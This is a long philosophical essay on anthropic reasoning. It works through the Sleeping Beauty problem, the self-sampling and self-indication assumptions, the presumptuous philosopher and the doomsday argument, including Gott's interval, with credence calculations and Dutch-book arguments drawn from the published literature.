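Lewis's numbers depend on a reference class that includes only Beauty. Suppose the class also contains a million observer-moments of other people, which exist however the coin lands. Then SSA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1/1,000,001 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2/1,000,002, so Beauty's credence in heads is almost exactly 1/3. A halfer who relies on SSA therefore needs a reason to leave other people out of the class.

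Elga agrees with Lewis that waking rules out no possible world. He thinks Beauty's credence in heads changes because what day it is has become relevant to how the coin landed. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her credence is 2/3 that it is Monday and 1/3 that it is Tuesday, so the weighted average is 1/3. Elga admits that this conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who knows what she will believe tomorrow should believe it today, provided she will neither learn anything nor suffer a mental mishap in between. Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, and the researchers give her the drug only after that.

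The Monday step draws the most criticism. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's numbers with an objection from Marc Burock. If the coin is tossed on Monday evening, a Beauty who hears that it is Monday also learns that the coin hasn't been tossed yet, which she can't learn if it was tossed on Sunday. Zhang therefore allows a Monday credence in heads of 1/2 for the late toss and keeps 2/3 for the early one. But Zhang also accepts that T1 and T2 are equally likely, and then 1/2 on Monday implies 1/3 on waking. Beauty's answer on waking would then depend on which evening the coin is tossed, which is hard to believe because she wakes on the same days with the same chances either way.

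Zhang also compares thirders to the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses is 2/3 because he counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, tails twice) as equally likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who gives Beauty's three situations 1/3 each just because they feel alike, but Elga doesn't do that. As *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* points out, his steps also work for biased coins. If the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, T1 and T2 are each three times as likely as H1, and Beauty's credence in heads is 1/7.

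### Half the experiments, a third of the awakenings

Suppose the researchers run the experiment a thousand times and get 500 heads. Beauty wakes 1,500 times, 500 of them after heads. Abramowitz (2025) notes in *Sleeping Kelly* that if she always says "heads", she is right in half of the experiments and at a third of the awakenings. Nobody disputes either fraction, but as in God's Coin Toss, more repetitions can't settle which one her credence should match.

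Zhang argues that thirders confuse the weight of an outcome with its probability. In a game that pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but the chance of heads is still 1/2. This is right about the game, but a player who pulls a random dollar from her winnings should be 1/3 confident that it came from heads. The physicist Berry Groisman separates the two questions with an example in which someone puts one green ball in a box after heads and two red balls after tails. Half of the tosses add a green ball, but only a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like asking the color of a ball taken out of the box, while Zhang thinks it is like asking which color a toss adds.

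Comparing a waking Beauty to someone holding one ball drawn from a box assumes the kind of random sampling that critics of the indifference principle reject. She is in one particular awakening, just as the other person holds one particular ball, but nobody drew that awakening from a box. Lewis cannot consistently make this objection, because he already treats Beauty as equally likely to be in either of the two tails awakenings and only objects to pooling them with the awakening after heads.

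Zhang is mainly interested in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a quantum coin lands both ways, in separate branches that each have weight 1/2. Na'ama Hallakoun, Groisman and Lev Vaidman give each awakening the full weight of its branch. The three awakenings then have equal weight, so the credence in heads is 1/3. Zhang replies that the weight belongs to the branch as a whole, however often Beauty wakes in it, and gets 1/2, so using a quantum coin does not settle the disagreement.

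### What the bets measure

The credence that scores best for Beauty depends on the same choice. Suppose she states a credence q in heads each time she wakes, and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the coin landed heads and q² if it landed tails. If the researchers penalize her at every awakening, her expected penalty is ½(1 − q)² + ½ × 2q², which is lowest at q = 1/3. If they penalize her once per experiment, it is ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is lowest at q = 1/2.

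Bets work the same way. Beauty can buy a ticket at each awakening that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Over the thousand runs she buys 1,500 tickets and collects $500, so she breaks even at 33 cents a ticket. If only one ticket per experiment counts, she breaks even at 50 cents.

A Beauty who pays 33 cents need not be a thirder. A halfer who expects to make the same choice at every awakening knows that she will buy two tickets if the coin lands tails, so she lowers her price. An evidential decision theorist would reason this way, because she treats her present choice as evidence of what she chooses at the other awakening and so evaluates both tickets together. A causal decision theorist considers only what her present choice brings about, which is one ticket. The highest price Beauty should pay therefore depends on both her credence and her decision theory.

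| Credence in heads | Causal: counts this ticket | Evidential: counts both tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

Two of the Beauties are vulnerable to known Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock built one against the causal halfer, who pays 50 cents. On Sunday she bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at each awakening she bets $10 on heads, with a few cents added to make each bet attractive. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way she loses about $5. Rachael Briggs built one against the evidential thirder, who pays 20 cents. On Sunday this Beauty bets $15 on heads, and at each awakening she accepts a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She also loses about $5 either way. The two Beauties who pay 33 cents turn down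 the awakening bets in both schemes.

Zhang concludes that Beauty should be an evidential halfer because causal decision theory does not suit the problem. The argument is that on Monday she can't treat Tuesday's choice as settled, since it is still in the future. Zhang adds that a causal halfer could avoid Hitchcock's trap by refusing to take part in the experiment. Neither point is strong. The drug stops Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, which is why a causal theorist leaves Tuesday's choice out, and refusing to play would protect anyone from any Dutch book.

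Abramowitz objects that these arguments all assume Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Suppose she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds each time she wakes. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything on tails every time, and the first heads would ruin her. Abramowitz instead has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, using the Kelly criterion. If she stakes a fraction b on tails, one heads experiment and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is largest at b = 1/3. She gets the same answer whether she plans on Sunday, with a probability of 1/2 for heads and two bets after tails, or on waking, with a probability of 1/3 for heads and one bet at a time.

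He also proves that no Dutch book can be made against a thirder who accepts only bets that she expects to make her wealth grow, and he constructs one against a halfer. On Sunday the halfer accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each awakening she accepts a bet that adds half to her wealth on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. She ends up poorer whichever way the coin lands. But this halfer judges each awakening bet as though it could happen only once. If she takes into account that she will make the bet twice on tails, she accepts it under the same condition as the thirder. Abramowitz has found a useful betting plan that both camps can follow, but it doesn't settle what Beauty should believe.

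### A visitor at the bedside

Suppose someone visits Beauty while she is awake and they tell each other everything they know. Can they rationally give heads different probabilities?

John Leslie thought that anthropic reasoning leads to disagreements of this kind. In his example, someone divides a hundred women at random into groups of ninety-five and five, and a coin toss decides which one to call the Heads group. An outsider is 50% confident that the Heads group is the larger. Each woman is 95% confident that her own group is the larger, even if it is the Heads group. Bostrom, in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, finds the mistake. A woman named Liz who doesn't know her group's name is also 50% confident that the Heads group is larger. If she learns that she is in it, she becomes 95% confident because she knows something the outsider doesn't. If he then hears that Liz,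 picked at random from the hundred, is in the Heads group, he moves to 95% too.

Bostrom then gives a case where SSA does produce a disagreement. A coin toss creates ten people on heads and one on tails. One more person, the bookie, exists either way, and everyone knows their role. The bookie is one of eleven people after heads and one of two after tails, so her credence in heads is (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/2) = 2/13. For a member of the group it is (10/11) / (10/11 + 1/2) = 20/31. Bostrom sees no paradox, because "I am the bookie" and "I am in the group" are different pieces of evidence. He also shows that, in a wide range of such cases, there is no bet from which both sides expect to gain. The disagreement disappears if the bookie meets one member of the group, drawn by lot, who knows how he was chosen. He reasons that he was ten times less likely to be drawn after heads than after tails, so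 his credence falls from 20/31 to 2/13, the same as hers.

Halfers have more trouble with Beauty's visitor. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* introduces Prince Probability, who doesn't know the day and walks into Beauty's lab at some moment during the 48 hours. She is awake for twice as long after tails, so if he finds her awake, his credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If he finds her asleep, it rises to 93% when each awakening lasts 23 hours, but barely above 50% when each lasts one hour. Beauty learns nothing about the coin from his visit. So if they must agree once they have met, her credence must have been 1/3 before he came in.

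The thesis also applies the Prince's calculation directly to Beauty, on the grounds that she might have been asleep. A halfer can object that the Prince could have opened the door and found her asleep, but Beauty could not have observed herself asleep. Her evidence is therefore subject to a selection effect that his is not. The argument then rests only on the demand that the two agree.

Gao (2018) rejects that demand in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*. In his version, an alien puts you to sleep, tosses a coin, and on tails also puts an exact clone of you in a second room. A friend then picks one of the two rooms at random and finds you there. She might have found an empty room after heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Gao says yours stays at 1/2, because she was equally likely to pick your room whichever way the coin landed. Both of you are right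 because you have different evidence. She knows that somebody was in the room, while you know that it was you, and you could not give her any description that distinguishes you from your clone.

Gao supports this with long-run counts. Over a thousand rounds you would see about 500 heads and 500 tails and meet your friend about equally often after each, while she would find her chosen room occupied about 750 times, 250 of them after heads. Her figures are correct. Your figures hold for a line of descent specified in advance, such as whoever keeps the original body, but not for most of the people who exist at the end. If every copy goes through the next round with its own toss, heads leaves one person and tails leaves two. After a thousand rounds, nearly all the copies remember tails in about two-thirds of their rounds. Gao can say that the other copies are irrelevant to you, but then he needs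 another reason to expect your own record to be even.

The halfer's disagreement with the visitor also depends on leaving him out of Beauty's reference class. Suppose the class contains her awakenings and the visitor, counted once, and he comes on a random day. Beauty is one of two members after heads, and her awakenings are two of three after tails. Multiplying by the coin's 1/2 chance gives her weights of 1/4 for heads and 1/3 for tails, so her credence in heads is 3/7. Before he opens the door, the visitor's weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/6 for tails. He has only half a chance of finding her awake after heads, so finding her awake lowers the heads weight to 1/8 and his credence is also 3/7. They now agree, but before the visit his credence in heads was 3/5, even though the coin was fair and he had only heard about it. Adding bystanders to the class moves his starting credence back towards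 1/2 and Beauty's down towards 1/3.

Barlow imagines an outsider who decides in advance to phone Beauty's room on Monday. Beauty answers whether the coin landed heads or tails, so both then know that it is Monday and have nothing else to tell each other. Barlow argues that they should now agree about the coin. The outsider has learned nothing about it and gives heads a probability of 1/2, but Lewis's Beauty gives it 2/3. This is a cleaner test than the Prince's visit, because the caller chose the day beforehand and both know which awakening they are discussing. It counts against Lewis but not against Gao, who also says 1/2 on Monday.

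Barlow generalises the problem to any finite number of rooms and proves that no probability assignment satisfies three plausible principles unless the number of observers is the same for every outcome of the experiment. The first is the indifference principle, applied to the occupied rooms. The second is that an insider and an outsider with the same information should agree about the coin. The third is that an insider who has just woken should give the coin its ordinary probability. In Beauty's case, giving up the third principle leaves exactly one assignment, with heads at 1/3. In Barlow's framework, arithmetic alone can't settle her credences, because she has to spread them over centred worlds, which here are pairs of a coin result and a day, and the coin's probabilities don't determine how.

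### Whether "is today Monday?" has a probability

Gao is a double halfer, but he doesn't need a new rule for conditioning. He denies that Beauty has any credence that today is Monday. In his view, she picks out "today" from the inside, as the day she is experiencing, and needs no further description of it. Someone outside the experiment, who treats the two days alike, tells them apart as Monday and Tuesday. "Today is Monday" mixes the two perspectives, so it has no probability. Without that probability, Elga can't set T1 equal to T2, and Lewis can't raise heads to 2/3. Gao adds that waking is no evidence, since Beauty can't observe herself failing to wake. Learning that this is the first awakening tells her only that she would have had it however the coin landed.

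In his Technicolor Beauty example, Michael Titelbaum tries to describe the day in terms that an outsider could use. A friend rolls a die on Sunday. If the number is odd, he shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, and if it is even, he reverses the colours. There are four equally likely combinations of coin and die. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with an even number, because she would then have seen only blue. The coin landed heads in one of the three remaining combinations, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same holds if she sees blue, so Titelbaum concludes that her credence should be 1/3 before she looks.

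Zhang objects that seeing red and seeing blue are not exclusive, since Beauty sees both after tails, and so the two results don't fix her credence beforehand. But Zhang accepts 1/3 given red, so a halfer would have to change her credence whatever colour she saw. Gao disputes the 1/3 itself with an analogy. On an island where every family has two children, a boy always answers the door if there is one. You knock at a house that you know has a boy, so the chance of two boys is 1/3. The boy who answers says that he is the older child. If you condition on the older child being a boy, you get 1/2, and you would also get 1/2 if he had said "younger". But you were bound to hear one or the other, so neither reply should change the chance from 1/3. Conditioning in this way would be right only if you had chosen the older child before you knocked, and Beauty didn't choose a colour before she looked.

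The boy, though, is a better match for Beauty than the visitor is. Half the boys on the island have a brother, so a boy who knows only this should put the probability that he has one at 1/2. Once he learns that he is the one who answered the door, he should say 1/3, because a boy with a brother answers only half the time. He then agrees with the visitor. His initial answer of 1/2 comes from counting boys, just as the thirder counts awakenings. Gao can reply that the island's families all exist together, whereas only one result of Beauty's coin toss occurs.

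A simple reply to Gao's claim about Monday is to put a calendar in the room next to Beauty's. She can wonder what it shows, as she might wonder about the colour of a marble in a closed box, and she can go and look. Gao answers that consulting this calendar means taking up an outsider's perspective, because a calendar that the researchers reset along with Beauty's memory would always show Monday. This is unconvincing, since the calendar next door is an object a few steps away, and she needs no theory of anyone else's mind to wonder what is printed on it. But the reply shows only that it makes sense for her to ask what day it is. After tails, the calendar shows Monday at one awakening and Tuesday at the other, and that gives Beauty no reason to assign the two days equal credence.

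Gao, posting as dadadarren, draws out the practical consequences in *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (2022). An alien cuts you in half and completes each half with a perfect copy of the missing part. The person with your original left side is called L. A commenter, benjamincosman, offers each person $1,000 for correctly saying "I am L" or $999 for correctly saying "I am not L". After a second round of splitting, he offers each of the four resulting people $1,000 for correctly saying "I am LR", the name of one of them, or $999 for correctly denying it. benjamincosman would say that he is L in the first game and that he is not LR in the second. In dadadarren's view, the copies can use expected value to work out how to earn the most money between them, but neither answer is better for any one of them. dadadarren would say yes in both games to save effort.

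The commenter then changes the set-up. Two machines pay out on the two answers, with the right machine in front of each person. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and it lands tails, so the machines stay where they are. Now dadadarren accepts the calculation, because a random process has determined which machine is in front of him. His position is consistent, and it matches the difference between the clones' random numbers and their room numbers. But it means that a question with no right answer has an obvious one after the coin toss, even though the toss didn't move the machines.

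## The presumptuous philosopher: should a larger population make a theory likelier?

A thirder gives tails twice the weight of heads because tails brings two awakenings, and few people find the resulting 1/3 probability of heads alarming. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom showed what the same weighting implies in cosmology. He imagines physicists in 2100 who have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. T1 says the universe contains a trillion trillion observers (10<sup>24</sup>), and T2 says it contains a trillion trillion trillion (10<sup>36</sup>). The physicists have no reason to prefer either theory, and they are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times likelier than T1.

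She is applying SIA correctly. Suppose that under either theory one observer in 10<sup>15</sup> is in exactly her subjective state. T1 then contains 10<sup>9</sup> such people and T2 contains 10<sup>21</sup>. Each theory has a prior of 1/2, so the weights are 1/2 × 10<sup>9</sup> and 1/2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and her credence in T1 is about one in a trillion. Even if the physicists get a result that is a million times likelier under T1, she will still favour T2 by a million to one.

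*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) asks what the philosopher should think if the experiment refutes T2, and traces her presumption to her certainty that no other theory with many observers is true. Suppose she had given a third theory, with as many observers as T2, a prior of only one in a million. Once T2 is refuted, she should favor that theory over T1 by about two million to one, so she need not accept T1 and call the result a fluke. This makes her more consistent but no less presumptuous, since she will now move to another populous theory whenever one is refuted.

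### Certain that the universe is infinite

Under SIA, the most populous theory wins however unlikely it seemed at first. Let a theory with prior ε contain n people in your state, and let its only rival contain m. Your credence in the first theory is

εn / [εn + (1 − ε)m].

If ε is one in a billion and m is a billion, the theory reaches 50% when n is 10<sup>18</sup> and 99.9% when n is 10<sup>21</sup>. As n grows without limit, the credence approaches 1. A theory with infinitely many people in your state therefore has credence 1 against any finite rival, provided that its prior is above zero. Dieks saw this in 1992, writing that the infinity of the universe "would become certain a priori" (quoted in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, 2014).

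SIA makes an infinite population certain, but if two theories both contain infinitely many people in your state, its formula compares infinity with infinity and gives no answer. Anyone who uses SIA therefore needs a measure, a way of weighting infinite populations, almost immediately.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, accepts an even stronger conclusion than the one Dieks feared. He thinks SIA gives strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, because your existence would then be guaranteed. He points out that some philosophers already hold views that imply this, such as David Lewis's claim that all possible worlds are real. But the formula gives as much weight to a universe with infinitely many copies of you and nobody else as to one containing every possible person.

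### A pool of possible people

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, agrees with the philosopher, provided that the two theories were about equally likely before anyone counted observers. He imagines that physicists have settled on a single theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, and want to know which kind we live in. In that case, the philosopher would be right to bet on a large one. Olum sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

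Olum defends this with two experiments that use a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. The experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. In the random version, she draws everyone from the pool by lot. If you find yourself in a numbered room, you should be 99% confident of tails, because tails made your selection a hundred times likelier. In the guaranteed version, she has promised you a place whichever way the coin lands, so you should stay at 50%. All sides accept both answers but disagree about which version resembles God creating people. Olum chooses the random one because a guarantee can cover at most ten people, so the other 990 on tails would have to reason differently, whereas creation gives nobody special treatment.

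The comparison depends on the pool. A volunteer who loses the draw can notice that she has lost, but someone God never creates can't notice anything. Adelstein tries to close this gap by imagining a googolplex of eggs. They all hatch into people on one hypothesis, but only a few million do on the other. If the people in the eggs had a few seconds to think before hatching, each could reason that her egg would probably not hatch on the second hypothesis, so hatching would be strong evidence for the first. Adelstein argues that those few seconds cannot matter, so anyone who hatches should reason the same way. A defender of SSA will say that they do matter, because they make the people in unhatched eggs observers. That answer is awkward, but the eggs, like Olum's pool, still provide a fixed list of candidates, and the dispute is over whether the real world has one.

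John Leslie's objection to SIA is closer to how scientists work. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik suggested that planets form only around stars at one distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose he had proposed this before anyone knew where the Sun was, and astronomers then found the Sun at that distance. Most scientists would count this as strong support. Suppose also that his theory allows planets around one star in a thousand, while its rival allows them everywhere. Under SIA, the rival starts ahead by a thousand to one because it implies more observers, and the discovery only brings the two theories level. Olum accepts this result, though he calls it quite counterintuitive.

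Olum does suggest a limit. A crank could claim that every planet has 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup> copies on "other planes", and no ordinary level of disbelief would outweigh that number. Olum says that a theory's prior should perhaps fall in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would exactly cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion. But applying the same penalty to theories about humanity's future would revive the doomsday argument. SIA cancels that argument because a larger total population makes your existence more likely by the same factor that it makes your early birth less likely, and the penalty would undo the first effect. Olum therefore needs a reason to penalise a large universe but not a long human history.

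### Presumption under the other rule

SSA also supports betting against the physicists, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in his 2022 doctoral thesis. Suppose that on both theories the Earth lies at the centre of a finite sphere of space, that T2's extra observers all live further out, and that everyone can tell how far from the centre she is. The number of people in the philosopher's state is then the same under T1 and T2, so under SIA she should wait for the experiment. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, she should bet on T1, because people in her state make up a trillion times smaller share of observers if T2 is true.

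| Rule | Nobody can tell where she is | Everyone can tell where she is |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | T2 by a trillion to one | Even |
| SSA | Even | T1 by a trillion to one |

Adelstein imagines archaeologists finding strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all much like us. A philosopher who accepts SSA replies that the data must be wrong, because otherwise almost everyone in her reference class would have lived long ago. With one quadrillion prehistoric people and about 100 billion since, only about one person in ten thousand would have lived as late as she does. If she began undecided, evidence favoring the huge prehistoric population by less than ten thousand to one would not convince her.

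Both Carlsmith and Adelstein add that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who is half confident in it and otherwise gives T1 and T2 equal credence has an overall credence in T2 of 75%. If she treats SIA as one more hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine, an experiment that refutes T2 will cut her confidence in SIA to about two in a trillion, while one that refutes T1 will raise it only to 2/3. She will therefore accept the physicists' result. This makes her response reasonable, but the objection to SIA still stands because it concerned what SIA itself implies. Until she has such a result, her half confidence in SIA also commits her to being at least half confident that the universe is infinite.

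### Adam and the twenty coins

In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Milan Ćirković found no compelling evidence for SIA except that it cancels the doomsday argument. Adelstein replies that no other view can cancel that argument, and that anyone who rejects SIA must accept even stranger results.

In his main step, he compares a world of 100 quadrillion people with a world of 100 billion. Suppose you think they are equally likely, and the larger one is no more likely to contain you. You are certain to be among the first 100 billion people if you live in the small world, but the probability is one in a million if you live in the large one. Learning that you are among the first 100 billion therefore makes the small world a million times more likely than the large one.

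Adelstein then applies this to Adam, who at first does not know who he is or when he lives. Suppose he knows that God will toss twenty fair coins. Unless they all land heads, God will create Eve, and she and the first man will have enough descendants to bring the total population to ten billion. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million. A voice then tells Adam that he is the first man. This was certain if all the coins land heads and had a probability of one in ten billion otherwise, so he should now favour twenty heads by about 9,500 to one, although God has not yet tossed the coins. Adelstein finds it absurd that the probability of a future event should depend in this way on its consequences.

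The arithmetic is right, but the argument relies on a period when Adam does not know that he is the first man. If he has always known this, he can restrict his reference class to people who know they are first. There is one such person however the coins land, so his credence in twenty heads stays at one in a million. His credences become incoherent, as those based on the narrowest reference class did in God's Coin Toss, only if he is at first unsure who he is and then finds out. Adelstein asks him to reason as though this had happened. The request is natural, since two men with the same evidence should not disagree merely because they learned it in a different order, but it is an additional premise. Without it, the conclusion does not apply to every alternative to SIA.

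*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* proposes a recent rule that shows how hard it is to avoid both the philosopher's conclusion and the problem with the coins. The rule multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick you. If there are M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the product is Mε × 1/M = ε. The population size cancels, so the rule doesn't favor a theory for having more observers.

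Neal's rule uses only the probability that someone with your memories exists, and he concedes that it seems open to the same objection as SIA. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and thinks the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, her existence makes her 99.9% confident that the chance is above one in a thousand. Under the newer rule, she learns only that observers are probable enough to have appeared somewhere.

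But for someone who knows her birth rank, extra people born later do not make it likelier that a person with her memories exists, while the chance of drawing her still falls as 1/M. The doomsday shift and Adam's confidence in twenty heads therefore remain.

Under SIA, Adam expects the coins to behave normally, because he knows that he is the first man and that descendants would add nobody in his state. Adelstein admits, however, that SIA affects beliefs about the past. If a run of royal flushes a century ago would have made a finite universe infinite, someone who accepts SIA should believe that the players were dealt those hands. He compares this to inferring from present traces that Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

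The distinction between past and future is less reassuring when copies are involved. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one in 100 million chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine will replace you overnight with a trillion sleeping copies. Tonight you give the ticket its ordinary odds. Tomorrow, whoever wakes should be ten thousand to one confident that it won. The ticket will probably lose, and then the one person who wakes will be just as confident that it won. You can foresee her mistake tonight. Adelstein can say that the draw is in the past by morning, but halfers refuse to accept the same predictable shift in Sleeping Beauty.

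### Chances inside a theory and doubts about theories

Azhar and colleagues, who weight the outcomes of a single theory by population but not rival theories, offer a way out of Adam's coins that does not depend on his ignorance. Their formula for the probability that some statement A is true of you is

Σ P(U) × n<sub>A</sub>(U) / Σ P(U) × n(U),

where the sums run over the universes that the theory allows, n(U) is the number of people in universe U who share your state, and n<sub>A</sub>(U) is the number of those for whom A is true. Applied to the two universes of their heart-attack example, it gives the risk of 3/5.

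Adam's coins are chance events within one theory, so while he is ignorant he thinks a large population overwhelmingly likely. When the voice speaks, his probability for twenty heads returns to one in a million. Azhar and colleagues can therefore reject SIA as a rule for comparing theories without having to expect twenty heads. They call the philosopher's conclusion a "patent absurdity", because any hypothesis could gain a high prior by adding the claim that it produces a colossal number of observers.

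Within a single theory, however, their philosopher is as presumptuous as Bostrom's. If a theory gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a universe with 10<sup>36</sup> observers and otherwise predicts 10<sup>24</sup>, with the same proportion of them in your state, then by the formula you should be a thousand to one confident that you live in the larger universe. So how confident you should be depends on whether we can distinguish different outcomes of one theory from rival theories.

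Their own derivation makes this difficult. It rests on two assumptions:

- If you know which universe is real, you are equally likely to be any of the people in it who share your state.
- If you know your number on a list of those people but not which universe is real, each universe that contains someone with your number keeps its ordinary relative probability.

Suppose a theory gives probability 1/2 each to a universe with a million people in your state and a universe with one, and the people in each are numbered from 1. If you learn that you are number 1, the second assumption makes the two universes equally likely. But in the large universe you were equally likely to have any of a million numbers. So before you learned your number, the large universe must have been a million times more likely than the small one.

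This reasoning applies equally to two rival theories in place of the two universes, and it then gives SIA. To avoid SIA, Azhar and colleagues have to drop the second assumption for theories. That is why their approach gave different answers in God's Coin Toss depending on whether a chance event or an unknown law decided the population.

There is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If a theory includes a fair coin, repeated runs would produce both outcomes equally often, and we can imagine listing the resulting universes, whereas a fixed law gives the same result on every run. A list in which half the universes obey one law and half obey another would describe only a physicist's ignorance. Yet Azhar and colleagues argue that ignorance is enough to justify indifference among clones. They point out that physicists treat the output of a computer's random-number generator as random,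 although a fixed algorithm produces it. If predictability in principle makes no difference there, it is hard to see why it should make such a difference when God decides how many people to create by checking whether some remote digit of pi is even.

Now suppose that a constant of nature has either a low value, which leads to one person in your state, or a high value, which leads to a million. You give each value a credence of 1/2. You are also evenly divided on whether the fundamental law fixes the constant or a chance event set it with even odds. Then you learn that you are number 1. Under the rule of Azhar and colleagues, your credence in the high value changes as follows.

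| What set the constant | Before learning your number | After learning you are number 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance event, even odds | 99.9999% | 50% |
| Unknown law, credence 1/2 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Evenly divided between the two | 75% | 0.0003% |

In the last case, your number also affects how you think the constant got its value. If chance set it, most people in the theory's list of universes live where the constant is high, and only about one in 500,000 of all those people is number 1. If a law fixed it at the low value, the one person who exists is certain to be number 1. You should therefore become 99.9996% confident that a law fixed the constant, even though every possibility you considered included a person with that number.

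SIA does not give this result, and neither does SSA with the people in your state as its reference class. Both treat the chance event and the unknown law alike, so once you know your number, your credence that chance set the constant is 1/2. Azhar and colleagues could also treat them alike, either by weighting theories by population, which would mean agreeing with the presumptuous philosopher, or by no longer weighting outcomes by population, which would mean giving up their answer in the heart-attack example.

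## The doomsday argument: being an early or a late human

Someone who learns that she is number 1 on a list learns something about the list's length. Every human has a similar number, a unique birth rank, which is her place in the birth order of everyone who has ever lived. Estimates of the number of births so far run from about 50 billion to 109 billion, depending partly on which prehistoric ancestors count as human, so everyone alive today has a rank somewhere near 100 billion. The clones' experiences felt the same, as did Sleeping Beauty's two awakenings, but an ice-age hunter, an office worker today and a colonist on a distant planet have very different experiences, and each could work out roughly where she stands in the order.

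In the doomsday argument, which Carter conceived and Leslie defended, a person treats this rank as evidence about how many people will come after her. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, works through an example with two possible totals. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Going by ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, you give the smaller total a credence of 5% and the larger one 95%. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, your rank is like the number on a ball from an urn. A rank near 100 billion has a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so the weights are

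- 0.05 × 1/(200 billion) for the smaller total
- 0.95 × 1/(200 trillion) for the larger total.

The smaller total now has about 53 times the weight of the larger, and your credence in it rises from 5% to 98%.

Your exact rank makes no difference, since under each hypothesis every rank up to 200 billion is equally likely. But the result depends on the prior: someone who began with a 50% probability of early extinction ends at 99.9%, and someone who began at one in a thousand ends at about 50%. Leslie stressed that the argument shifts probabilities and does not show that the end is near. He hoped it would persuade people to work harder at preventing disasters.

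A small total number of humans need not mean early extinction either. At 150 million births a year, the total would rise from about 100 billion to 200 billion in less than 700 years. If the population shrank until there were only ten thousand births a year, those 100 billion births would take ten million years.

### What the 5% describes

Under SIA, the larger total gets a thousand times more weight because it contains a thousand times more people. Before you consider your rank, your credence in the smaller total is therefore only 1 in 19,001. Your rank then favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which exactly cancels the extra weight SIA gave the larger one.

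| Rule | Credence in 200 billion, ignoring your rank | Credence in 200 billion, knowing your rank |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all humans in the class | 5% | 98% |
| SIA | 0.005% | 5% |

Under SSA, the 5% is a person's probability before she takes her birth rank into account, while under SIA it is the probability she ends with. People who estimate the danger from wars and asteroids know which century they live in, which seems to support SIA.

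Bostrom answers people who refuse to revise their original estimate. He imagines a Mr Simpson who tosses a coin to choose between the ten-ball urn and the million-ball urn, draws ball 7 and still says the odds are fifty-fifty. It helps to ask him what he would have thought before he saw the number, and Bostrom says we can ask this even about someone who always knew the number.

Simpson, though, knows that the coin chose the urn before he drew the ball. Nobody formed a comparable estimate of humanity's future before knowing which person she was. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, similarly objects to SIA that people do not start out overwhelmingly confident of a galactic future and then adopt an ordinary opinion when they learn the date. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, says that the usual formulations of the doomsday argument have so many problems that it is hard to get his philosophy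 students to the underlying question of what prior a person should have about her place in the world.

### Gott's interval

In 1993 Richard Gott published a version that needs no prior. If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are not seeing it in the first or last 2.5% of its life, and so a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By this argument it had a 95% chance of lasting between ten weeks and 312 more years, and it fell twenty years later.

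For humanity, Gott counted births instead of years, because most people in a growing population live in its later, more crowded period. With 60 billion births so far, the formula gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. He concluded that the chance of humans colonising the galaxy is about one in a billion. The result depends heavily on whether one counts births or years. Olum reports that counting years, with 200,000 years of human history so far, gives an interval of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. At 150 million births a year, 2.3 trillion births would take only about 15,600 years.

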